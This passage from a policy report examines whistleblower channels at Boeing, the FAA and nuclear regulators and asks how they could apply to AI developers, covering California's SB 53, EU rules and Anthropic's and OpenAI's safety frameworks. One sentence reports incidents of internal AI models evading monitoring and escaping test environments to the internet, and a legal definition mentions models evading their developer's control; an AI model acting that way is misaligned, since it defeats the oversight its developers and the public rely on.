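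His experience also shows how little seniority helps an employee get a concern addressed. He had direct access to the head of the 737 program and still waited more than five weeks for a meeting. After he wrote to the chief executive, he dealt mostly with lawyers, whose job included limiting the company's liability for the crash he was writing about. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with him, and did so only after members of Congress publicly pressed it.

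### The 2016 survey of delegated staff

A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which is a better measure of how common pressure was than individual cases. More than 520 members of the ODA unit responded, and 39% of them, roughly 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four-fifths of that group said they had experienced it more than once.

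In their comments, members gave several causes, including heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about serving as both an FAA representative and a Boeing expert. Some of the pressure may therefore have come from the job itself rather than from managers. The survey also asked about perceptions, and some members may have counted an ordinary argument as pressure. But members know best when they feel pressured, and even half the reported share would have been a serious problem in a system that depends on their independence.

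When members of Congress pointed out at a hearing in October 2019 that nearly two in five of those surveyed had felt undue pressure, Muilenburg replied that 97% understood how to report it. The two figures are compatible, since employees can know how to report pressure and still feel it. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat ODA members and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it.

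### When the FAA overruled its own experts

A member of Boeing's ODA unit who resists the company needs the FAA's backing. The committee described two disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. One concerned the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments of a broken engine might cut. Eighteen FAA officials had recommended against the position their managers took.

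The other concerned lightning protection on the 787. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a strike and keep it from igniting the fuel. In late 2018 the company decided to drop the foil, and it built about 40 sets of wings that way before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

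Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. Boeing did not deliver any of these planes before the FAA approved the change. But an FAA official told the committee's staff that he saw the early production as a way to game the system, because Boeing could then argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars. Managers may have good technical reasons to overrule specialists. Still, if the FAA's own engineers can lose an appeal within a week, a Boeing employee has less reason to risk a career by refusing to sign.

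The FAA acted slowly on complaints about pressure. In November 2018 it opened a formal action over undue pressure on ODA members, and Boeing asked for three extensions before replying. The FAA later proposed a penalty of $1,066,655. It alleged that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that Boeing managers from outside the ODA had pressured or interfered with members between September 2018 and May 2019, which would mean this continued for months after the Lion Air crash.

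### The 2020 reform and John Barnett's complaint

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it unlawful for a supervisor at a company that builds large airliners to interfere with an ODA member's delegated work. Interference includes harassing, berating or threatening members, and giving them other duties that conflict with the delegated ones. Boeing's staff had named conflicting duties as one of the causes of pressure in 2016.

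The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, organized procedures for finding hazards, judging their severity and checking that the remedies work. Boeing had promised such a system in its settlement with the FAA. At a hearing in April 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee heard that the expert panel's findings on Boeing showed the need for a system "with teeth". The FAA issued its rule that year. It requires manufacturers, among other things, to have a confidential reporting system that employees can use without fear of reprisal, and it gave existing manufacturers about three years to comply.

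Employees who have suffered reprisals have to rely on an older aviation law, known as AIR21, which Congress passed in 2000. The 2020 Act explicitly extended it to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Like nuclear workers, they file complaints with OSHA, but they have only 90 days to do so instead of 180.

John Barnett's case shows how slow the AIR21 process can be. Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint in January 2017 alleging that managers had retaliated against him for reporting defects. Boeing denied retaliating. OSHA found in the company's favor, and Barnett appealed to a Labor Department judge. In March 2024, more than seven years after filing, he died by suicide during a visit to Charleston to give evidence in the case. No judge had yet ruled on whether Boeing had retaliated.

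Barnett's allegations of retaliation therefore remain unproven. But colleagues deciding whether to report a defect could see that a complaint might take the rest of a career to resolve. Barnett also had no legal right to move a stalled case to federal court, a right that nuclear workers have after a year.

### Speak Up and the expert panel

After the crashes, Boeing started Speak Up, a reporting system that lets employees raise safety and quality concerns without going to their own supervisor. Dave Calhoun, who succeeded Muilenburg as chief executive, publicly urged employees to raise concerns. A panel that Congress ordered in the 2020 Act then examined whether employees felt able to do so.

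The panel's members came from the FAA, airlines, labor unions and the safety departments of other aerospace companies. They conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed over 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. They also used surveys. Boeing could not easily dismiss the panel as uninformed about the industry, although some members worked for the company's customers or competitors.

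The panel made 27 findings in its February 2024 report. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel described a "disconnect" over safety between senior managers and the rest of the workforce, and found that employees who check Boeing's planes doubted they could raise issues without retaliation. Isidore and Wallace (2024) noted in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* that the panel had found no "objective evidence" of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's claims.

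According to the panel's report, which the FAA published, the managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline were often also responsible for investigating safety reports, sometimes within their own chain of command. This is the most important finding for the design of a reporting system.

Assigning a report to the employee's own manager can undo the benefit of a separate reporting channel. Suppose a mechanic uses Speak Up to report that her team skips an inspection when it is behind schedule. If the company assigns the report to the manager who sets the team's schedule, he has a reason to find nothing wrong. He may also recognize her from the details, and he will rate her work next month. At Hanford, by contrast, the rules bar an employee's immediate supervisor from investigating the employee's concern unless the employee agrees.

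The panel also examined Boeing's reorganized ODA unit. It found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere and made members' independence clearer. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) records that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. A furlough ranking determines who goes first when the company cuts jobs. A manager can use it to retaliate quietly by moving an engineer down the list without mentioning safety, and the harm may come a year later.

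At Millstone, a board reviewed disciplinary actions for signs of retaliation before they were taken. A similar review could also cover pay and rankings. Better still, people with no stake in the certification schedule could set ODA members' pay.

The panel established that employees feared retaliation and that managers had opportunities to retaliate, but it did not determine how often retaliation happened or investigate particular incidents. Its findings are still strong evidence that Speak Up had not become a credible channel about five years after the crashes.

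The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In its September 2024 update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA agreed with all of them and promised to track the completion of each. Tracking can confirm that Boeing has rewritten a procedure, but somebody independent would have to interview employees again, as the NRC did at Saint Lucie, to find out whether they are less afraid.

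### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the plane had left Renton without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug for a repair without recording its removal, so nobody knew to check that the bolts were back.

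Mexico Business News' *Boeing Faces US$3 Million FAA Fine for Safety Issues* reports that in June 2025, after a 17-month investigation, the NTSB blamed the accident on shortcomings in Boeing's oversight of manufacturing and safety and on ineffective FAA inspections and audits. The plane came from the same factory where Pierson had warned about people bypassing procedures, though the accident doesn't prove that he was right about the planes of 2018.

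A reporting system would have helped only if somebody had noticed the missing record or the missing bolts, or had reported earlier that workers were opening parts of the plane without documenting it. Reports of undocumented work are more useful because they can come before anything has gone wrong, but they may require employees to report their own team's habits.

Boeing said that employee submissions about safety and quality rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with 2023. Like the NRC's allegation counts, this figure is ambiguous, because employees may have become much more willing to report after the blowout or may have had more to report. The timing suggests greater willingness, since the blowout was in the news, managers were asking for reports, and employees had unusually good reason to think that someone would read them. Such a rise may fade with the publicity.

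### Pressure to sign, again

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the blowout. It had found hundreds of quality system violations at Renton and at a supplier's factory in Kansas. It also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed an ODA member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the plane did not comply with the standards, Michigan Public reported.

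This happened after the 2020 Act, after Boeing had reorganized the unit, and while the expert panel was studying it. One case is little evidence of how often members came under pressure, and the member had at least reached an independent judgment. But the reason for the pressure was a delivery date, which members had also given as a reason in 2016.

Boeing had 30 days to respond. It said it was reviewing the proposed fine and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight. The FAA said the amount was the most the law allowed. The fine covered hundreds of violations but was less than 3% of the list price of a single MAX, which the House committee put at more than $121 million. A fine of that size gives a company little financial reason to delay a delivery.

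The FAA could influence Boeing more strongly by taking back work it had delegated. In September 2025 it was still inspecting every 737 MAX and 787 before delivery, a task it had previously left to Boeing, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA Proposes $3.1 Million Fine Against Boeing for Safety Violations* (2025). This removes the conflict of interest for that one decision, and it can delay deliveries, which costs Boeing more than the fine. But the FAA cannot take back all the certification work it has delegated, so it still needs ODA members who will refuse to sign and tell it why. In October 2024, a government oversight report warned that the agency had not resolved complaints of undue pressure on these members.

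## Whether AI developers are enough like these industries for the precedents to apply

A Boeing engineer who doubted a design could check it against the FAA's rules, and Boeing could not deliver the plane without the FAA's approval. A researcher at an AI company who doubts a new model may have no detailed rule to cite, and the company does not need a US agency's license to release it. The methods of nuclear plants and airlines could therefore be a poor guide for AI developers, or the lack of outside control could make good internal channels more important at AI companies than in those industries.

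The argument for borrowing these methods has four premises:

1. People inside an organization see its dangers first.
2. Commercial pressure discourages them from speaking up.
3. In nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight, certain features of speak-up channels counter that pressure.
4. AI developers resemble those industries in the respects that make the features work.

Critics mostly attack the fourth premise, but the other three also need some qualification.

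### Insiders and the pressure on them

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, picked at random from public lists of notable cases. At least 90% worked for the organization they exposed, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half first reported inside the organization, but more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report.

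This is weak support for the first premise. Lists of famous whistleblowers consist mostly of employees, so a sample from them will too. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded. A better reason to accept the premise for AI, at least before a release, is that few people outside the company can examine the model then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes recent incidents in which developers' internal models evaded monitoring, escaped from isolated test environments and reached the open internet because of weak internal controls. Staff were best placed to notice those weaknesses beforehand.

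After a release, outsiders may find more risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that thousands of outside testers are willing to look for them, far more than any developer employs.

The evidence for the second premise is suggestive. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The paper gives no percentages, and one of the advocacy groups behind the paper ran the survey, so the replies show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

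According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, OpenAI made departing employees choose between giving up equity they had already earned and signing a contract that barred them from criticizing the company for life. OpenAI apologized after the terms became public and promised to drop them. Even without such contracts, staff who own shares have a financial reason to want a release to go ahead.

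AI researchers also move easily between companies. This should make them less afraid of losing a job, but it lets them leave instead of reporting a concern, and the people who stay may never hear about the concern. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, an essay on how a developer could pause dangerous work, adds that engineers can take their insights to another company. A manager who agrees to stop a project may see a competitor continue it.

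### A failed copy on the railroads

The evidence for the third premise is mixed even in the industries it comes from. Millstone's staff became more willing to use their company's program, but Boeing's employees still feared retaliation years after the company introduced Speak Up.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare reporting systems in nine industries. They attribute the success of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports, partly to its protections for people who report and to the FAA's early consultation with the industry. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

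Those 23 may employ much more than 3% of railroad workers, so the figure could understate the system's reach. Still, most railroads did not join despite a trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality, and railroads resemble airlines far more than AI companies do. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because those companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

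### The case for borrowing

Supporters see the weakness of AI regulation as a reason to strengthen internal reporting, because the public depends more on employees when there are fewer inspectors. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article largely about bias, argues that whistleblowing is particularly effective where companies increasingly regulate themselves.

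Wilson and colleagues present aviation as both a model and a warning. They praise aviation workers' right to refuse work they reasonably believe breaks the rules, because it can stop a dangerous activity while somebody investigates. They criticize how slowly retaliation complaints are handled, noting that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate John Barnett's. They also note that after another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died, more than ten employees who had not known of one another came forward. Boeing could dismiss them more easily one at a time than as a group.

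Their proposed law would correct some of these faults. If the Labor Department had not decided a retaliation case within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. The law would also cover contractors, who do much of the testing of AI systems.

Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, recommend a "trust but verify" approach. They argue that policy should draw on developers' knowledge because developers understand their models best, but that others must be able to check developers' claims, including through whistleblower protection and independent testing. The report also describes the confidential aviation system when it considers how governments could collect reports of AI incidents. According to the report, such systems work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, and some organizations fail to report even when the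 law requires it.

Other work draws on how these industries learn from accidents. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, recalls that after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC began a research program that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. Ortega wants a government agency to have similar powers to investigate AI incidents and make developers change their safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to follow aviation in separating reporting from liability and having independent bodies investigate.

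AI developers could start learning from near misses before a disaster happens. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Supporters also argue that AI does not have to be very similar to these industries. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but it supports studying the precedents more than it supports adopting them.

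### The case against

The first objection is that AI has few settled standards for deciding what counts as a reportable fault. An inspector can check a weld against an engineering code, but Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Aircraft also operate in a well-defined setting, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) observes, while people can use AI for almost anything. Even fixing a reported fault may not help much. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a model can score better on a safety measure just because it has become more capable, even if the overall risk has not fallen.

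Vague standards also help companies that want to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. One carmaker denied that a problem was a safety issue and later recalled cars because of it.

A reader's comment on *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a partial answer. The reader says that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing long specifications of how a model should behave. Staff can report departures from a specification. But the developer wrote it and can rewrite it, whereas a nuclear plant cannot rewrite its own license.

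Regulation is also much weaker. The NRC could keep Millstone's reactors shut until the company treated its employees better, but no US agency can hold back a model because of how its developer treats employees. AI developers also lack the labor unions that help run aviation safety action programs (ASAPs). Without a union, staff have no representative on the committee and cannot collectively withdraw if the company breaks its promises.

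Secrecy also limits outside help. Wilson and colleagues argue that fears about trade secrets are overblown, because an employee can often report a worrying test result without revealing how the model works, or can report it only to government officials. But LawAI notes that the federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with officials applies only to suspected violations of law. Security is a harder problem, because a report explaining how a model could help build a weapon is itself dangerous, so fewer people can safely read it.

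One proposed remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both hosted pilot programs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the programs as valuable but limited in scope.

Finally, borrowed practices can become empty rituals. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, another LessWrong post, looks for lessons in organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Its author calls it rough notes and found no strong takeaway. One commenter argued that checklists from aviation and medicine suit well-understood work, which most AI research is not. The commenter predicted that companies would copy practices that don't fit, follow them only for show, and gradually get used to ignoring them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly warns against treating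 a safety culture as a tool that a company can install.

This is a serious objection to copying checklists but a much weaker one to copying speak-up channels, because employees can fear their managers whatever the company makes. The same reader thought a culture of reporting was worth copying. An AI developer does not need a science of AI evaluation to hide the name of an employee who raises a concern, appoint an investigator from outside the project and respond promptly.

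The fourth premise is therefore about half right. AI staff keep quiet for much the same reasons as nuclear and aviation staff, so program features that address those reasons should work at AI labs too. Features that depend on the law, an agreed standard or a regulator's power need a substitute. Three differences between the industries determine what that substitute would have to do.

### A danger that breaks no rule

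A nuclear technician who reports a skipped test can cite a license condition, but an AI employee who reports a danger may have no comparable rule to cite. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though tests show it can effectively help users make biological weapons once they get around its safeguards. If an employee told the government, California's general whistleblower law would protect them only if the release broke a law or regulation.

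This weakens the legal protection against retaliation. It also removes most of what an ASAP offers, because a regulator can't waive a penalty for conduct that isn't an offense.

One adaptation is to protect reports about the danger itself. LawAI points to an Illinois law that covers a good-faith belief in a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. California has since added protection for reports of some severe AI risks. Under such laws, how large a danger must be is open to dispute, so employees can't be sure in advance that they'll be protected. Wilson and colleagues would interpret reasonable belief broadly, to protect people who are honestly mistaken.

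Another adaptation is to treat a developer's public commitments as the rules employees can report it for breaking. Wilson and colleagues want the law to protect staff who make such reports. Bommasani and colleagues suggest considering wider protection because releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may not break any law. Using commitments this way gives staff something definite to cite, but it also rewards companies that promise little, so employees need a way to object to the policy itself. Microsoft's framework allows this, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

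### A forecast that nobody can yet check

If an engineer reports a cracked pipe, someone can measure the crack. But a claim that a model will be useful to criminals, or will behave worse outside the laboratory, is a forecast, and competent people may still disagree about it after seeing all the evidence.

Investigation is the borrowed feature that would work least well at AI developers. An employee concerns program (ECP) decides whether it can substantiate a concern, and it can seldom substantiate a forecast. If the program usually answers "not substantiated", staff may conclude that it is useless or biased, even if it is neither.

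Much depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. Some researchers propose that developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An employee would then only have to find a gap in the argument, not prove that the model is dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes support for using safety cases in release decisions, but treats it as an open question whether they suit a technology that changes so quickly.

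*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for research that can provide evidence of absence. A test that finds no dangerous ability is reassuring only if it would probably have found one if it existed. The paper also draws on extended peer review, which brings in people beyond the usual specialists when the facts are uncertain and the stakes are high.

Developers can fairly object that somebody can always imagine a stronger test, so a company that had to satisfy every critic would never release anything. It would help if developers and critics agreed before the test how much effort is enough, because neither side would yet know which answer favored it.

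### Months instead of years

Leading AI developers release new models every few months, whereas nuclear plants run for decades and a decision about one may take years. At least 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That may be soon enough for ongoing wrongdoing, which typically lasted about three years in cases where the end date was known, but in a year an AI company may have replaced the model in question more than once.

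The short interval before a release mainly weakens appeals and outside investigations. An inquiry that met the NRC's six-month target for simpler allegations, or Hanford's 90 working days for concerns unrelated to health or safety, could still finish after the release. But frequent releases also mean that a late report can be put to use sooner. A developer that learns its test method is poor can use a better one on the next model a few months later, whereas a flaw in a reactor's design may remain for decades.

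Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for serious AI incidents, in which a company would notify the government soon after discovering an incident and add the details later. The same approach could work inside a company, where senior managers would get a short warning at once and the full investigation would follow. Embedded evaluators could also save time, since they would already know the company's systems when a concern arose.

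### One weak evaluation, three channels

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of 40 test tasks related to biological weapons. A new model solves 14, or 35%, and the company plans to release it in 15 working days. A researcher on the evaluation team thinks the testers, who had only two days, did too little to bring out what the model can do. She repeats ten of the tasks with better prompts and software tools, and the model solves six of them, up from three.

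Her result is worrying but inconclusive. A model that solves 45% of such tasks on average, which is below the threshold, would still solve six or more out of ten about a quarter of the time. The head of evaluations replies that the team followed its plan and that no test is exhaustive.

Under an employee concerns program (ECP) with rules like Hanford's, her supervisor could not investigate the concern unless she agreed. The ECP would try to keep her name from others, though colleagues who knew about the repeated tests would guess it. Its staff would have three working days to evaluate the concern if they classed it as a serious condition, but 20 if they classed it as a lesser hazard, and that later deadline would fall five working days after the release.

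The investigator could find out whether the team had followed the framework. If the framework required testing with software tools and the team had skipped it, the employee concerns program could substantiate the employee's concern within days. If it required only "adequate" testing, the investigator would need a specialist's opinion, and most of the company's specialists might work on the evaluation or the release. Even a finding in the employee's favor would go to managers as a recommendation.

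An aviation safety action program would help most if a tester had made a mistake, such as accidentally running the model with a setting that lowered its score. A promise of correction without punishment might lead the tester to report the mistake before the release, and without that report nobody else might ever notice it.

The researcher, though, has no error of her own to report. There is also no regulator with a penalty to waive, and probably no union to fill the third seat on the committee. If a committee accepted her report, it could recommend longer tests, but the head of research could refuse. Over time the committee might find that many evaluations had been rushed, which would help with later models but come too late for this one.

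NASA's dissent procedure suits her case best, because everyone already knows the facts and the disagreement is about what they mean. She and the head of evaluations would write down what they agree on, including the two days of testing and both sets of results, followed by each side's position and reasons. Managers one level up, from both the release project and the technical side, would decide. She could appeal their decision, eventually to the chief executive.

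The appeal procedure doesn't hide the employee's name, so she would need protection from retaliation. NASA also lets a manager proceed at risk while an appeal is pending, and an AI developer with the same rule could release the model before anyone had decided the appeal. The company could later switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall copies that users had already downloaded. The chief executive who hears the last appeal may also be the person who promised investors the release date.

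A developer could address the first problem by postponing the release until the managers one level up had decided, which need not take more than a few days. It could address the second by sending the written positions to the managers and an embedded evaluator at the same time, much as Millstone's overseer reported to the company and the NRC together. The evaluator could not stop the release, but the chief executive would know that someone outside the company had read the objection.

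## AI developers' concern channels measured against the precedents

The researcher who doubted her company's biological-weapons test would have some legal protection if she worked in California. In September 2025, the state's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the state's general whistleblower law, it protects some AI staff who report a danger that breaks no law and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

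### What SB 53 requires

The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold since then, or done so without announcing it.

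A large developer must give staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents an internal process with these features:

- They can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.
- The company updates the person every month on its investigation and on what it has done.
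- At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

In 2005 the NRC similarly recommended that nuclear employers keep people who raise concerns informed, even if they want to stay anonymous. California makes the updates compulsory. The quarterly report also makes it harder for a manager to hide a concern, because the directors will see it.

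The timetable suits a danger that develops slowly better than an imminent release. The researcher's company planned to release its model in 15 working days, so the first monthly update and the next quarterly report could both arrive too late to affect the decision.

Her protection would depend on what the company's safety framework required. If it required testing with software tools and the team had skipped that step, the company would have broken the law, because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following its own framework. Any employee could report that. If the framework required only "adequate" testing, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage,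 in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Her result, six tasks solved out of ten, might not be enough. The Institute for Law & AI points out that good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. She could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the act if the company punished her. The company could probably identify her, since few people can use the channel and the act does not forbid the company to try to find out who reported.

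### Retaliation and the limits of the act

SB 53 is tougher on retaliation than the aviation law that John Barnett relied on, under which he waited more than seven years without a ruling. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The employee can also ask a court to block the punishment while the case continues. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding on temporary relief, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff, a concept familiar from the nuclear industry.

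The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for classifying a developer as large. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more, so the fine is not the only deterrent.

The choice of whom to protect has drawn more criticism. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an early version of the bill covered contractors as well as employees and set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The final act lowered the threshold to 50 but left contractors out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Concentrating on risk staff is defensible because their reports are likely to be better informed. But AI companies often hire contractors to test their models' safety, and the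 act does not protect those contractors if they report what they find. The NRC, by contrast, holds a nuclear plant's owner responsible for how its contractors treat their workers.

It is also unclear who would act on a report. An employee can report directly to the state's Attorney General, who has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Companies must report critical safety incidents to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. By contrast, an NRC inspector who confirms an allegation can refer it to the agency's enforcement system.

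Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would reward companies that promise little. SB 53 partly avoids this by also protecting reports of danger, but only for risk staff and only when the danger meets the law's high threshold.

### Europe, Congress and other states

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects more people, covering contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive. People can report inside the organization, to a public authority or, in some urgent cases, to the public. Since August 2, 2026, the directive has explicitly covered violations of the EU AI Act. The European Commission began enforcing the act the same day, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act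 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, runs its own whistleblower tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It promises feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes two further routes: a complaint form open to anyone and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

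This is the closest thing AI staff have to the NRC's allegation program, because the office that receives the report also enforces the rules. Its main limit is that it only covers dangers that involve a breach of EU law. In addition, most people who work on the leading US models are in California, and it is uncertain how much the directive would help them against an American employer.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, so they would not always have to identify a broken rule. Grassley argues that companies' nondisclosure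 agreements discourage people from reporting concerns, and 22 groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

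Like California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but another bill in Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act, could displace all three. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would "federalize" the state laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). AI staff in California could then lose some of SB 53's protections unless Congress wrote similar ones into federal law.

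### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Developers have also made their own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On speak-up culture, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less. The scores measure what companies had written down, not how they behaved, so a company with a low score may still treat its staff well.

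In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The company also committed to protecting them from retaliation and to not using non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments appear to predate the policy's third version, which Anthropic issued in February 2026.

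OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no guarantee against retaliation. OpenAI has published a separate policy on raising concerns, so the low score does not mean OpenAI lets managers punish employees for speaking up.

The table applies the five questions to the two frameworks and SB 53. A dash means the assessment's discussion mentions no term on that point, though the company's internal policy may have one.

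| | SB 53's minimum for large developers | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the concern? | The company chooses | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for reports about that officer | – |
| What protects the person? | Anonymity and a right to sue | Anonymity and a promised policy against retaliation | A whistleblower policy, without a promise against retaliation |
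| Who can force a change? | Company leaders, or the state if the company broke the law | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, whose decisions the board can reverse |
| How does the person learn the outcome? | Monthly updates | – | – |
| Who outside can see whether it works? | The state, through reports that reach it | Reviewers who check roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures | – |

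Anthropic's arrangement has a conflict of interest because the Responsible Scaling Officer receives employees' reports and also approves decisions to train and release models. An employee might therefore report a rushed test to the person who had accepted its result. Boeing's reporting system had a similar weakness, because managers sometimes investigated reports from their own chain of command. The route to the board helps if a report is about the officer's conduct, but an employee who thinks a test was too weak may not see the report as an accusation against anyone and may send it to the officer anyway.

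OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, which gives it more power than the managers who heard most of the earlier warnings. If a concern reaches the board, the process resembles the last stage of NASA's dissent procedure. A separate advisory group reviews safety evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

Most of the 12 companies had not adopted governance practices that other industries have used for years. More than half scored zero for internal audit, and most scored zero for having an executive risk officer. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that this gap may exist because companies have not adopted mature practices they could copy from banking, nuclear power and aviation. Measuring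 the danger of a new model, by contrast, may require methods that don't exist yet.

### Features that the precedents had

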